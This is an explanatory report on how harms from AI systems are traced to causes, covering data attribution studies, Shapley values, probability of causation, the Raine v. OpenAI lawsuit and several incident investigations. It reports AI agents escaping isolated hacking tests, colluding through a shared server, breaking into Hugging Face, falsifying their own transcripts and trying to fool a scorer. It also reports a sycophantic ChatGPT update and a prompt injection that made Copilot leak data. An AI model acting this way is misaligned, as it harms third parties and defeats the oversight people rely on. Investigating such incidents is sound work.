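
| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 40.4 | 39.2 | 42.1 |
| Gradient size only | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

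Without the control, a precision of more than four times chance would look like success. The precision was this high because of how the training algorithm works. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with the bonus had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning without identifying what it learned there. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance.

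Scoring each response separately gave inconsistent results across runs. After a correction for fluency, the gradient's direction distinguished the behaviour in the second and third runs, and its size did so in the first and third. When Nautiyal had the second run's model generate new responses and repeated the analysis, the result for direction was no longer distinguishable from chance. An investigator with only one run could have concluded that either measure worked or that it did not.

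An earlier version of the code also recorded only the first 65,536 parameters. These excluded the ones for the trigger words, so its scores could not have reflected the behaviour.

The study used one small model and one artificial behaviour, so attribution may work better elsewhere. The gradient of the trigger word alone, rather than of the whole response, did point in the right direction in all three runs. Attribution may also help with less demanding tasks. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to discard some rollouts during training, and reports that this is more efficient than treating all rollouts as equally useful.

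### How far the methods agree

If several methods picked out the same training examples, an investigator could have more confidence in those examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's activations, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

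Rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods and little between families, and the correlation between gradients and similarity in meaning was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only for shared words and similarity in meaning.

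When methods disagree, a single ranking is weak evidence in a dispute. The disagreement does not show that any method is wrong, since they may measure different kinds of influence. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. Both a developer accused of training on harmful material and the accuser could do this.

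### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

The measured effect of a training example also depends on what the investigator does to it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to pick 2.5 percent of a model's fine-tuning examples, then compared the effects of deleting them, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses while keeping the prompts. They mainly studied whether models admit that a question has no known answer. In four models, rewriting the selected examples had strong effects, larger than those of rewriting random examples, while deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

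The researchers repeated the experiment with one model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The unmodified model scored 84.1. The columns show which examples the researchers changed.

| | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
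| Doubled in weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten to comply | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

The influence formula predicts the effect of changing examples' weights, and its predictions were wrong in the first two rows. Doubling the weight of examples that should strengthen refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those that should weaken it raised the score. Deleting either group had the same effect. The ranking still had some value, because rewriting the first group to comply did much more damage than rewriting random examples.

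Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can identify good places to intervene even when deletion does little. For a diagnosis, though, deletion tests whether the original examples contributed to the behaviour. A strong effect from rewriting them does not show that the old text was to blame, because rewriting tests what the new text does. Similarly, Goodfire's 78 percent reduction from swapping labels includes the effect of teaching the model to refuse, so the 63 percent reduction from removal is the better estimate of what the original examples had contributed.

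### Comparison with random removal

The most informative check on any attribution is the ablation used for the bank's loans, which here means retraining without the top-ranked examples and comparing the result with retraining without an equal number of random ones. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee did this on a mixture of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, using each method to remove 6,000 examples.

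| Examples removed by | Share of bad examples removed (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random choice | 50 | 13.9 |
| Influence functions | 71 | 12.2 |
| Comparison of activations | 68 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 76 | 2.7 |
| Language model reading each example | 97 | 0.0 |

Removing the examples flagged by influence functions reduced misalignment by a third, but removing random examples (second row) achieved most of that reduction. With 800 answers per model, the remaining difference of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance. Counting the bad examples a method finds is also not enough to judge it. Influence functions found slightly more of them than the comparison of activations did, but the resulting retrained model was misaligned twice as often as the one from the activation method.

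BehaviorTrace's planted behaviour passed this check in an earlier, very similar set of runs. Removing the rollouts that received the bonus reduced the behaviour on 7, 3 and 6 of 20 test prompts in the three runs, while removing random rollouts changed nothing. So the bonus taught the behaviour, even though the attribution methods could not reliably find the rollouts responsible.

Rosser and Lee then turned to ordinary fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, using a small sample of 25,000 examples to save money. They looked for the sources of seven of the model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of the habits, removing the top-ranked 10 percent of examples worked no better than removing a random 10 percent, whichever method they used. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings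 are valid", yet the model kept producing it. Deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not make the model use less bold type.

Refusal of harmful requests was the exception, because removing the examples that a probe or a language model ranked highest did reduce it. This fits Goodfire's result, which also concerned refusals. Training on coding problems alone did not teach the model to refuse, but adding the top-ranked quarter of the examples did. The other habits appeared even after training on coding problems alone, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in an earlier stage, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for these habits, even though an attribution method that ranks examples will still place some at the top.

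## Dividing a harm among several causes

Even a perfect attribution method could fail to find the cause of a harm, because a harm may need several causes at once. Suppose a developer makes two changes to a chatbot. Change A is a new reward signal that favours answers users like, and change B lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations. The developer tests every combination and measures the percentage of harmful answers:

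| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 1 |
| With A | 1 | 9 |

Together, the changes add 8 points. If the developer adds either change alone to the old chatbot, the rate stays at 1 percent, so neither change seems to matter. If the developer removes either one from the new chatbot, the rate falls to 1 percent, so each change seems responsible for all 8 points. Both results are correct, but the first experiment measures the effect of each change without the other, while the second measures its effect when the other is present. Neither shows how many of the 8 points belong to A. OpenAI suspected that a combination of this kind caused ChatGPT to flatter its users after a 2025 update.

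### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among its contributors. It comes from a 1953 work on game theory, where the total is what a group of players earns by cooperating. Here the players are the changes. The developer adds them one at a time in every possible order and notes how much each one raises the rate when it arrives:

- If A comes first, A adds 0 points and B adds 8.
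- If B comes first, B adds 0 points and A adds 8.

Averaged over the two orders, each change gets 4 points. For *n* changes, let *v*(*S*) be the harm that a set *S* of changes adds. The Shapley value of change *i* is then

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*. The values always add up to the total harm, and a change that never makes a difference gets a value of zero.

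A value of 4 does not mean that removing A would lower the rate by 4 points. In this example it would lower it by 8. Two other chatbots give the same Shapley values but need different repairs:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley values | What removes all the added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 and 4 | Undoing either |
| Either change is enough | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 and 4 | Undoing both |
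| Effects add up | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 and 4 | Undoing both |

An engineer therefore learns more from the four measured rates than from the two shares. The shares are more useful when people have to divide something, such as the cost of a repair, but the equal split depends on giving the same weight to both orders of adding A and B. If A had been in the chatbot for years and B arrived last week, one could reasonably expect the team behind B to have tested the combination.

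Measuring every combination also takes much more computation as the number of changes grows. Ten changes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and for a language model each might take a separate training run, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of orders.

### Shares of a drop in performance

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to explain why a model does worse in a new place. In parallel work, Cai and colleagues split such a drop between the mix of people and the relationship of traits to outcomes. Zhang and Singh's team can divide it more finely, among all the variables in a causal graph:

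1. Draw the graph. Each variable, together with the arrows that lead into it, is one mechanism. An example is the way patients' vital signs depend on their age.
2. For a given set of mechanisms, imagine a population in which those work as they do in the new place and all the others work as they did in the old one.
3. Estimate the model's error on that population by reweighting records from the old place.
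4. Do this for every set, and average each mechanism's effect over all the orders.

The two-bin model that moved to a new town shows how the averaging works. Its error rose from 14 to 35 percent. Changing only the mix of patients would have raised it to 30 percent, and changing only the relationship between traits and outcomes would have raised it to 15. The mix therefore adds 16 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes second, which averages 18, and the relationship accounts for the other 3. With the same data, Cai and colleagues' formula attributes about 19 points to the mix and 2 to the relationship, because it handles the interaction between them differently.

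The method assumes that the causal graph is known and all its variables are recorded, that the mechanisms can change independently of one another, and that whatever occurs in the new place also occurred in the old one, since otherwise there are no records to reweight. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the method also needs labelled data from both places.

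The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose a model predicts that *Y* will be half of *X*, and the averages of both rise from 0 to 2. A change in *X* explains the extra error if *X* causes *Y*, but a change in *Y* explains it if *Y* causes *X*. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the mean squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, so investigators cannot work out the causal direction from the size of the increase and have to know it from another source.

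The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between these regions, so they removed some older patients from the training data to create a larger drop. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0. The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5 percent, to the change in patients' ages.

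They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model, which shrank the drop by 36.6 percent. This is decent evidence that the method found the planted fault, but it doesn't confirm the 29.5 percent figure, because nobody knew the true share. The two percentages also need not match, since a Shapley share describes the old model's error and retraining produces a new model.

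Later researchers have applied the idea to larger systems. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it to separate the effect of a different scanner from the effect of a different annotation method. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) traces a shift back through a product's components, but notes that its first step locates the shift without explaining it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* warns that a change in the population and a fault in data processing can alter the same recorded feature, so an analyst may mistake one for the other. That was the problem at the two hospitals that extracted emergency visits from their records in different ways.

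### The part that belongs to chance

Part of a harm may come from the random seed alone. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well, and the seed helps determine which of them training produces. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained models for images, medical scans, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed. The models scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that matters in practice. If a changed environment were the only cause, all the versions should have got worse together.

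An investigator can use the same procedure to estimate how much of a gap is due to chance. Suppose the bank's model has a false positive rate of 25 percent in the adviser's town and 15 percent elsewhere. The bank trains nine more versions with new seeds. All are as accurate overall, and their false positive rates average 20 percent in the town and 15 percent elsewhere. About half of the 10-point gap then comes from the data and the training procedure, and the other half from the particular version that the bank happened to use. (All the versions learn from the same loans, so the exercise cannot reveal bad luck in which borrowers were in the data.)

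*Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues, who found that measures of group fairness varied substantially from one training run to the next and traced the variation to randomness in training. The choice of model type can matter too. In hospital data, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found a gap between two types of model in 5.7 percent of subgroups. When it compared five types, at least one pair differed in 42.4 percent of subgroups, although not all five were equally accurate. Its ranking of the most affected subgroups was almost unrelated to the ranking in a second part of the data (a correlation of 0.03), so naming the worst-affected group from a single split would be risky.

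Chance can also make a repair look successful, because retraining with a correction usually changes the random elements of training too. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86 percent of medical imaging classification papers had more than a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring their model better than another. It then accounts for variation between random seeds, which increases the evidence needed for such a claim.

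A developer may still be to blame for a harm caused by an unlucky seed. If equally accurate versions of the model differ in how they treat a group, the developer could have trained several and chosen among them. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) provides methods for sampling equally accurate models and finding the fairest. The bank should test its chosen version on new data, because the best of ten probably did well partly by luck.

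### From the output to the injury

A wrong output usually injures someone only if a person acts on it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which chest X-rays doctors read first. Of 1,000 seriously ill patients, the model labels 100 as healthy. Doctors notice the mistake in 20 of these cases, and the other 80 patients wait. Most of those 80 recover anyway or come back in time for treatment, but 20 of the model's 100 errors end in lasting damage.

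Each of those 20 injuries happened only because the model made an error and a doctor did not catch it, just as the chatbot gave harmful answers only when both changes were present. A correct output or an attentive doctor would have prevented the injury, so the hospital and the developer can each blame the other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes harm as typically arising from a combination of people's behaviour, a system failure and poor oversight by others. Courts ask whether the defendant was a "but-for" cause, meaning the injury would not have happened without the defendant's contribution. Both the hospital and the developer meet that test in the X-ray case, so it does not divide the injury between them.

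The number of injuries caused by the model also depends on what would have happened without it. Here are four possible comparisons:

| What the hospital could have used instead | Injuries with that alternative | Injuries attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A flawless system | 0 | 20 |
| A better model already on sale | 10 | 10 |
| Doctors reading X-rays in order of arrival, as before | 15 | 5 |
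| No X-rays at all | 250 | −230 |

Under the last comparison, the model prevents 230 injuries. A buyer choosing between products needs the second row, while a patient asking whether the hospital should have switched to a model needs the third. Amsterdam made the third kind of comparison when it checked both its caseworkers and its welfare model and found that they were biased in different directions.

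A net figure can undercount the people a model injured. The 5 extra injuries in the third row could be 5 additional patients, with the other 15 being people the old system would also have injured. Or the model could have injured 20 patients whom the old system would have treated in time, while sparing 15 others. The totals are the same, but the model is responsible for 5 people's injuries in the first case and 20 in the second.

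The definition of harm is itself disputed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person only if they would have been better off without it. On the causal account, the decision must have caused the harm. The accounts can differ on a patient whom the old system would also have missed. The model did not leave that patient worse off than the old system would have, but its label sent them to the back of the queue.

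### A raised rate and a single victim

Suppose researchers run a perfect trial of a chatbot. They randomly assign 10,000 people to use it and 10,000 not to, and everyone complies. A certain harm occurs in 150 of the users (1.5 percent) and 100 of the non-users (1 percent). The chatbot therefore adds 50 cases, a third of the cases among users.

It is tempting to tell each victim that there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot was to blame. The trial does not show this, because it cannot show what would have happened to any one user without the chatbot. Two quite different populations would produce the same result:

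| Among 10,000 people | Harmed either way | Harmed only with the chatbot | Harmed only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot protects nobody | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| The chatbot protects 100 people | 0 | 150 | 100 |

In both populations, 150 people come to harm with the chatbot and 100 without it. But the chatbot was necessary for the harm in only a third of those 150 cases in the first population, compared with all of them in the second.

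Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity. It is the probability that someone who used the chatbot and came to harm would have escaped the harm without it. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm with the chatbot and *p*₀ the rate without it, a trial can establish only that

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁

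With rates of 1.5 and 1 percent, the lower limit is 0.005/0.015, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.015/0.015, or one. A larger trial would measure these rates more precisely but would not bring the limits together.

Assuming *monotonicity*, which epidemiologists also call "no prevention", fixes the probability at one third. Monotonicity means the chatbot protects nobody from the harm, which rules out the second population. Whether this is plausible depends on the product. Asbestos presumably prevents no lung cancer, but a chatbot might talk one user out of self-harm and encourage it in another.

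*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) shows that information about subgroups can narrow the range without this assumption. Suppose half the people in the chatbot trial are teenagers, and 2.5 percent of teenagers are harmed with the chatbot and 0.5 percent without it, while for adults the rates are 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The overall rates are still 1.5 and 1 percent. But the probability of necessity is at least 2.0/2.5, or 80 percent, for a teenage victim, while the lower limit for an adult victim is zero. In an example from the paper, a treatment reduces the overall rate of harm from 45 to 25 percent but is still necessary for at least 60 percent of the cases that occur under it, so a product that helps on average can be the likely cause of a particular injury.

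Without a trial, the one-third figure may be wrong even if monotonicity holds, because people who confide in chatbots may already be more troubled than others. If 1.2 percent of users would have come to harm without the chatbot, the excess is 0.3 of the 1.5 percentage points, or a fifth of the cases instead of a third.

These limits matter in court, where a claimant in a civil case usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. Some American courts have therefore required evidence that a product at least doubles the risk, as a federal court in California did in 2004 for breast implants and cancer. If nothing else distorts the comparison, a doubled risk guarantees that the probability of causation is at least one half. But *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that the probability can also exceed one half when the risk less than doubles. The chatbot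 multiplies the risk by 1.5, so a victim would fail the doubling test, but the probability that it caused the harm could be anywhere from one third to one. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) concludes that scientific evidence can at best give a range in such cases.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and makes several causal claims:

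- GPT-4o, the model he used, had features that fostered dependence, including a memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt.
- In May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation.
- In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. His use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages about self-harm increased tenfold.
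- ChatGPT drew him away from his family and discouraged him from letting them see how he felt.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam Raine's death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also pointed to his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

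Much of what each side says could be true. A long history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out ChatGPT as a but-for cause, because his death may have required both. The referrals to help are evidence that the chatbot did some good, but they do not cancel the effect of its other answers. The rise in his use after February 2025 fits the family's account, but he may also have turned to the chatbot more because his condition was worsening for other reasons.

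The two sides also use different comparisons. The complaint's account of the rule changes suggests comparing what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had still refused to discuss self-harm, while OpenAI's emphasis on his earlier history suggests a comparison with a life in which he never used ChatGPT. A court could find that he would have been at serious risk without any chatbot and still find that the older rule would have saved him.

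No experiment has measured either difference, and running one would be unethical. But lawyers in this case have a record of what he wrote and how ChatGPT answered, which an average from an experiment would not provide. The complaint alleges, for example, that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the full transcripts confirm this, they show a moment when a different answer might have led someone to help him, though nobody can know whether it would have saved his life.

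Other courts may soon face the same question. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), claims of negligence and wrongful death are likely to depend on causation and on the facts of each case. In February 2026, a judge coordinated the Raine case with others in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that by July there were about two dozen suits over ChatGPT and self-harm or other injuries, and that the families' lawyers expected at least 50. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

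## Investigations after an incident

The lawyers in the Raine case can go through Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT message by message. Developers do something similar when one of their models fails, working backwards from what went wrong to the cause with whichever methods the evidence allows.

Suppose that refusals in the debt adviser's town doubled in the spring. The bank could proceed like this:

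1. *Fix the timeline.* Set the weekly refusals beside the dates of every change to the model, its data, the threshold and the instructions to loan officers. A change that came after the rise cannot have caused it.
2. *Reproduce the behaviour.* Run the refused applications through a stored copy of the model. If the scores come out as low-risk, the fault is probably in the loan officers' decisions or in the software around the model.
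3. *Find where it concentrates.* Compare branches, types of loan and versions of the model.
4. *Form rival explanations.* If the model misreads seasonal income, refusals should have risen mainly among seasonal workers. If loan officers have become stricter, they should have risen among everyone with a middling score.
5. *Test them.* Start with a test on which the explanations disagree, and change one thing at a time.
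6. *Repair and check.* See whether refusals fall among new applicants, and whether anything else gets worse.

Investigations seldom follow this order. A developer usually has to stop the harm before knowing the cause, and the quickest ways to stop it, such as withdrawing the model, can make the behaviour harder to reproduce. If a repair fails, investigators also have to go back and look for other explanations.

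### What developers would have to record

The bank can do none of this without a stored copy of the model and a list of changes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records investigators need when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. They borrow from aviation, where investigators look for causes at several levels, from an airline's procedures down to a pilot's mistake. For agents, they propose three kinds of cause:

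- *System factors* are the same on every occasion. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in the agent's behaviour. An agent can overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good plan incorrectly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

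The first two kinds lead to the third, which leads to the incident. Investigators can use the scheme to form hypotheses, but outsiders rarely have the evidence to test them. In 2025, for example, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions and that the model had followed them, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from the user's own instructions or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Better recognition of malicious instructions would fix only the first of these two faults.

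They ask developers to keep three sets of records:

| Record | Contents | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved pages, written reasoning, outputs, actions, times | What information the agent had, and what it did |
| System documentation | Exact version and settings, with a log of changes to data, training and code | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
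| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether the fault was outside the model |

An incident report would contain an edited version of the logs, and the developer would keep the full version for investigators. Storing all logs is expensive and threatens users' privacy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing. There may therefore be no logs of a harm discovered several months later.

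A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces before it answers or acts. This text is very useful to investigators because it can contain an explicit plan to cheat, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Public incident databases contain little information from internal records, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. One database gives "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. An investigator with internal records might have determined whether, for instance, the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had caused the remarks.

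### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into a harmless habit of the company's models, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The trail of evidence is unusually complete, partly because uses of a word are easy to count.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Nobody found these increases alarming until a bigger one came with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

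The investigators then checked which responses mentioned goblins most often. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If the models had only picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone does not show that training was the cause, since the prompt itself asks for playfulness and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

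OpenAI compared outputs that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A signal unaffected by creature words would have favoured them in about half. Because both outputs answered the same task, the subject of the conversation cannot explain the difference. However, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing the goblin with something duller and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself raised the score.

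This still left a third of the mentions unexplained, because training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the prompt, in other words, they also roughly tripled without it, from a lower level. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and proposed a loop that could have strengthened it. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain goblins. The model then writes more of them, developers reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model learns the habit again from those. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls,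 ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

The transfer is an inference. Another reward signal with a similar bias could have raised both rates, and the goblins in the fine-tuning data show that the loop was possible but not how much it contributed. An ablation, here a second training run without the Nerdy reward, would show whether the other mentions disappear too. OpenAI reports no such run, and few companies would pay for one to explain mentions of goblins. Transfer is still the most plausible explanation, given how readily the models fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaved on other subjects.

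The repair had mixed results. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the withdrawal, as expected, because the Nerdy personality had produced two thirds of the mentions. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent. This fits the transfer explanation, because the habit no longer depended on the prompt. A later model trained without the reward and on the filtered data would be a fairer test of the repair, although its success would not show which of the two changes had worked.

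### The sycophantic update

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious fault with less evidence. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The problem was obvious two days later. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

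OpenAI restored the old version, which removed the fault but did not identify which part of the update had caused it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's "early assessment" was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a combined effect, as with the invented chatbot whose two changes were harmful only together. OpenAI published its assessment a week after the update and described no experiment that added the changes one at a time.

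Before the launch, automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial in which a small number of users received the new version. But the trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had just begun to reward those ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

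None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, which also made diagnosis harder. Investigators can count mentions of goblins in old conversations and training data, but they need a reliable way to score sycophancy before they can trace it through a training run.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI investigated both the goblins and the sycophancy by itself. Outsiders helped investigate an incident in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had set up the tests so that each agent would work alone and without internet access. But agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

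Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

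The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators relied on moments when an agent happened to look up the time and estimated the other times from the number of steps in between.

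The investigators had to establish how much of the evidence they had. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, so they could not show how many agents declined to take part, just as Amsterdam's past investigations could not show what applicants who aroused no suspicion were like. The set was also incomplete. When the investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered about 30 percent of the activity.

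For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. This time the investigators drew 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely source of another six. METR concludes that the agents in the set wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at 94.6 percent.

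The fuller set changed the findings. METR used it to calculate that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. From the same set, METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, at least 96 in all, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

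### AI as the investigators' reader

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents searched every transcript for behaviour such as deceiving people, picked out examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

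Some of this work was poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being examined. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI agent reviewed the case again and suggested that the first summary had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

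The model that read and labelled the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but could not rule it out. The investigators checked samples by hand, though the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. People could have measured the error rate of the AI's labels by reading a random set of transcripts in full, but the investigators had hardly any time for this in six days. A similar check with hand-labelled samples had exposed the useless detectors of watermarks in web images.

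### What the inquiry could conclude about motive

The tests gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which it had to exploit to retrieve a secret code as proof. Many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents on the board soon worked out other ways to produce the code, but they had also read the published paper about the test and inferred that a scorer would check their method. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the code.

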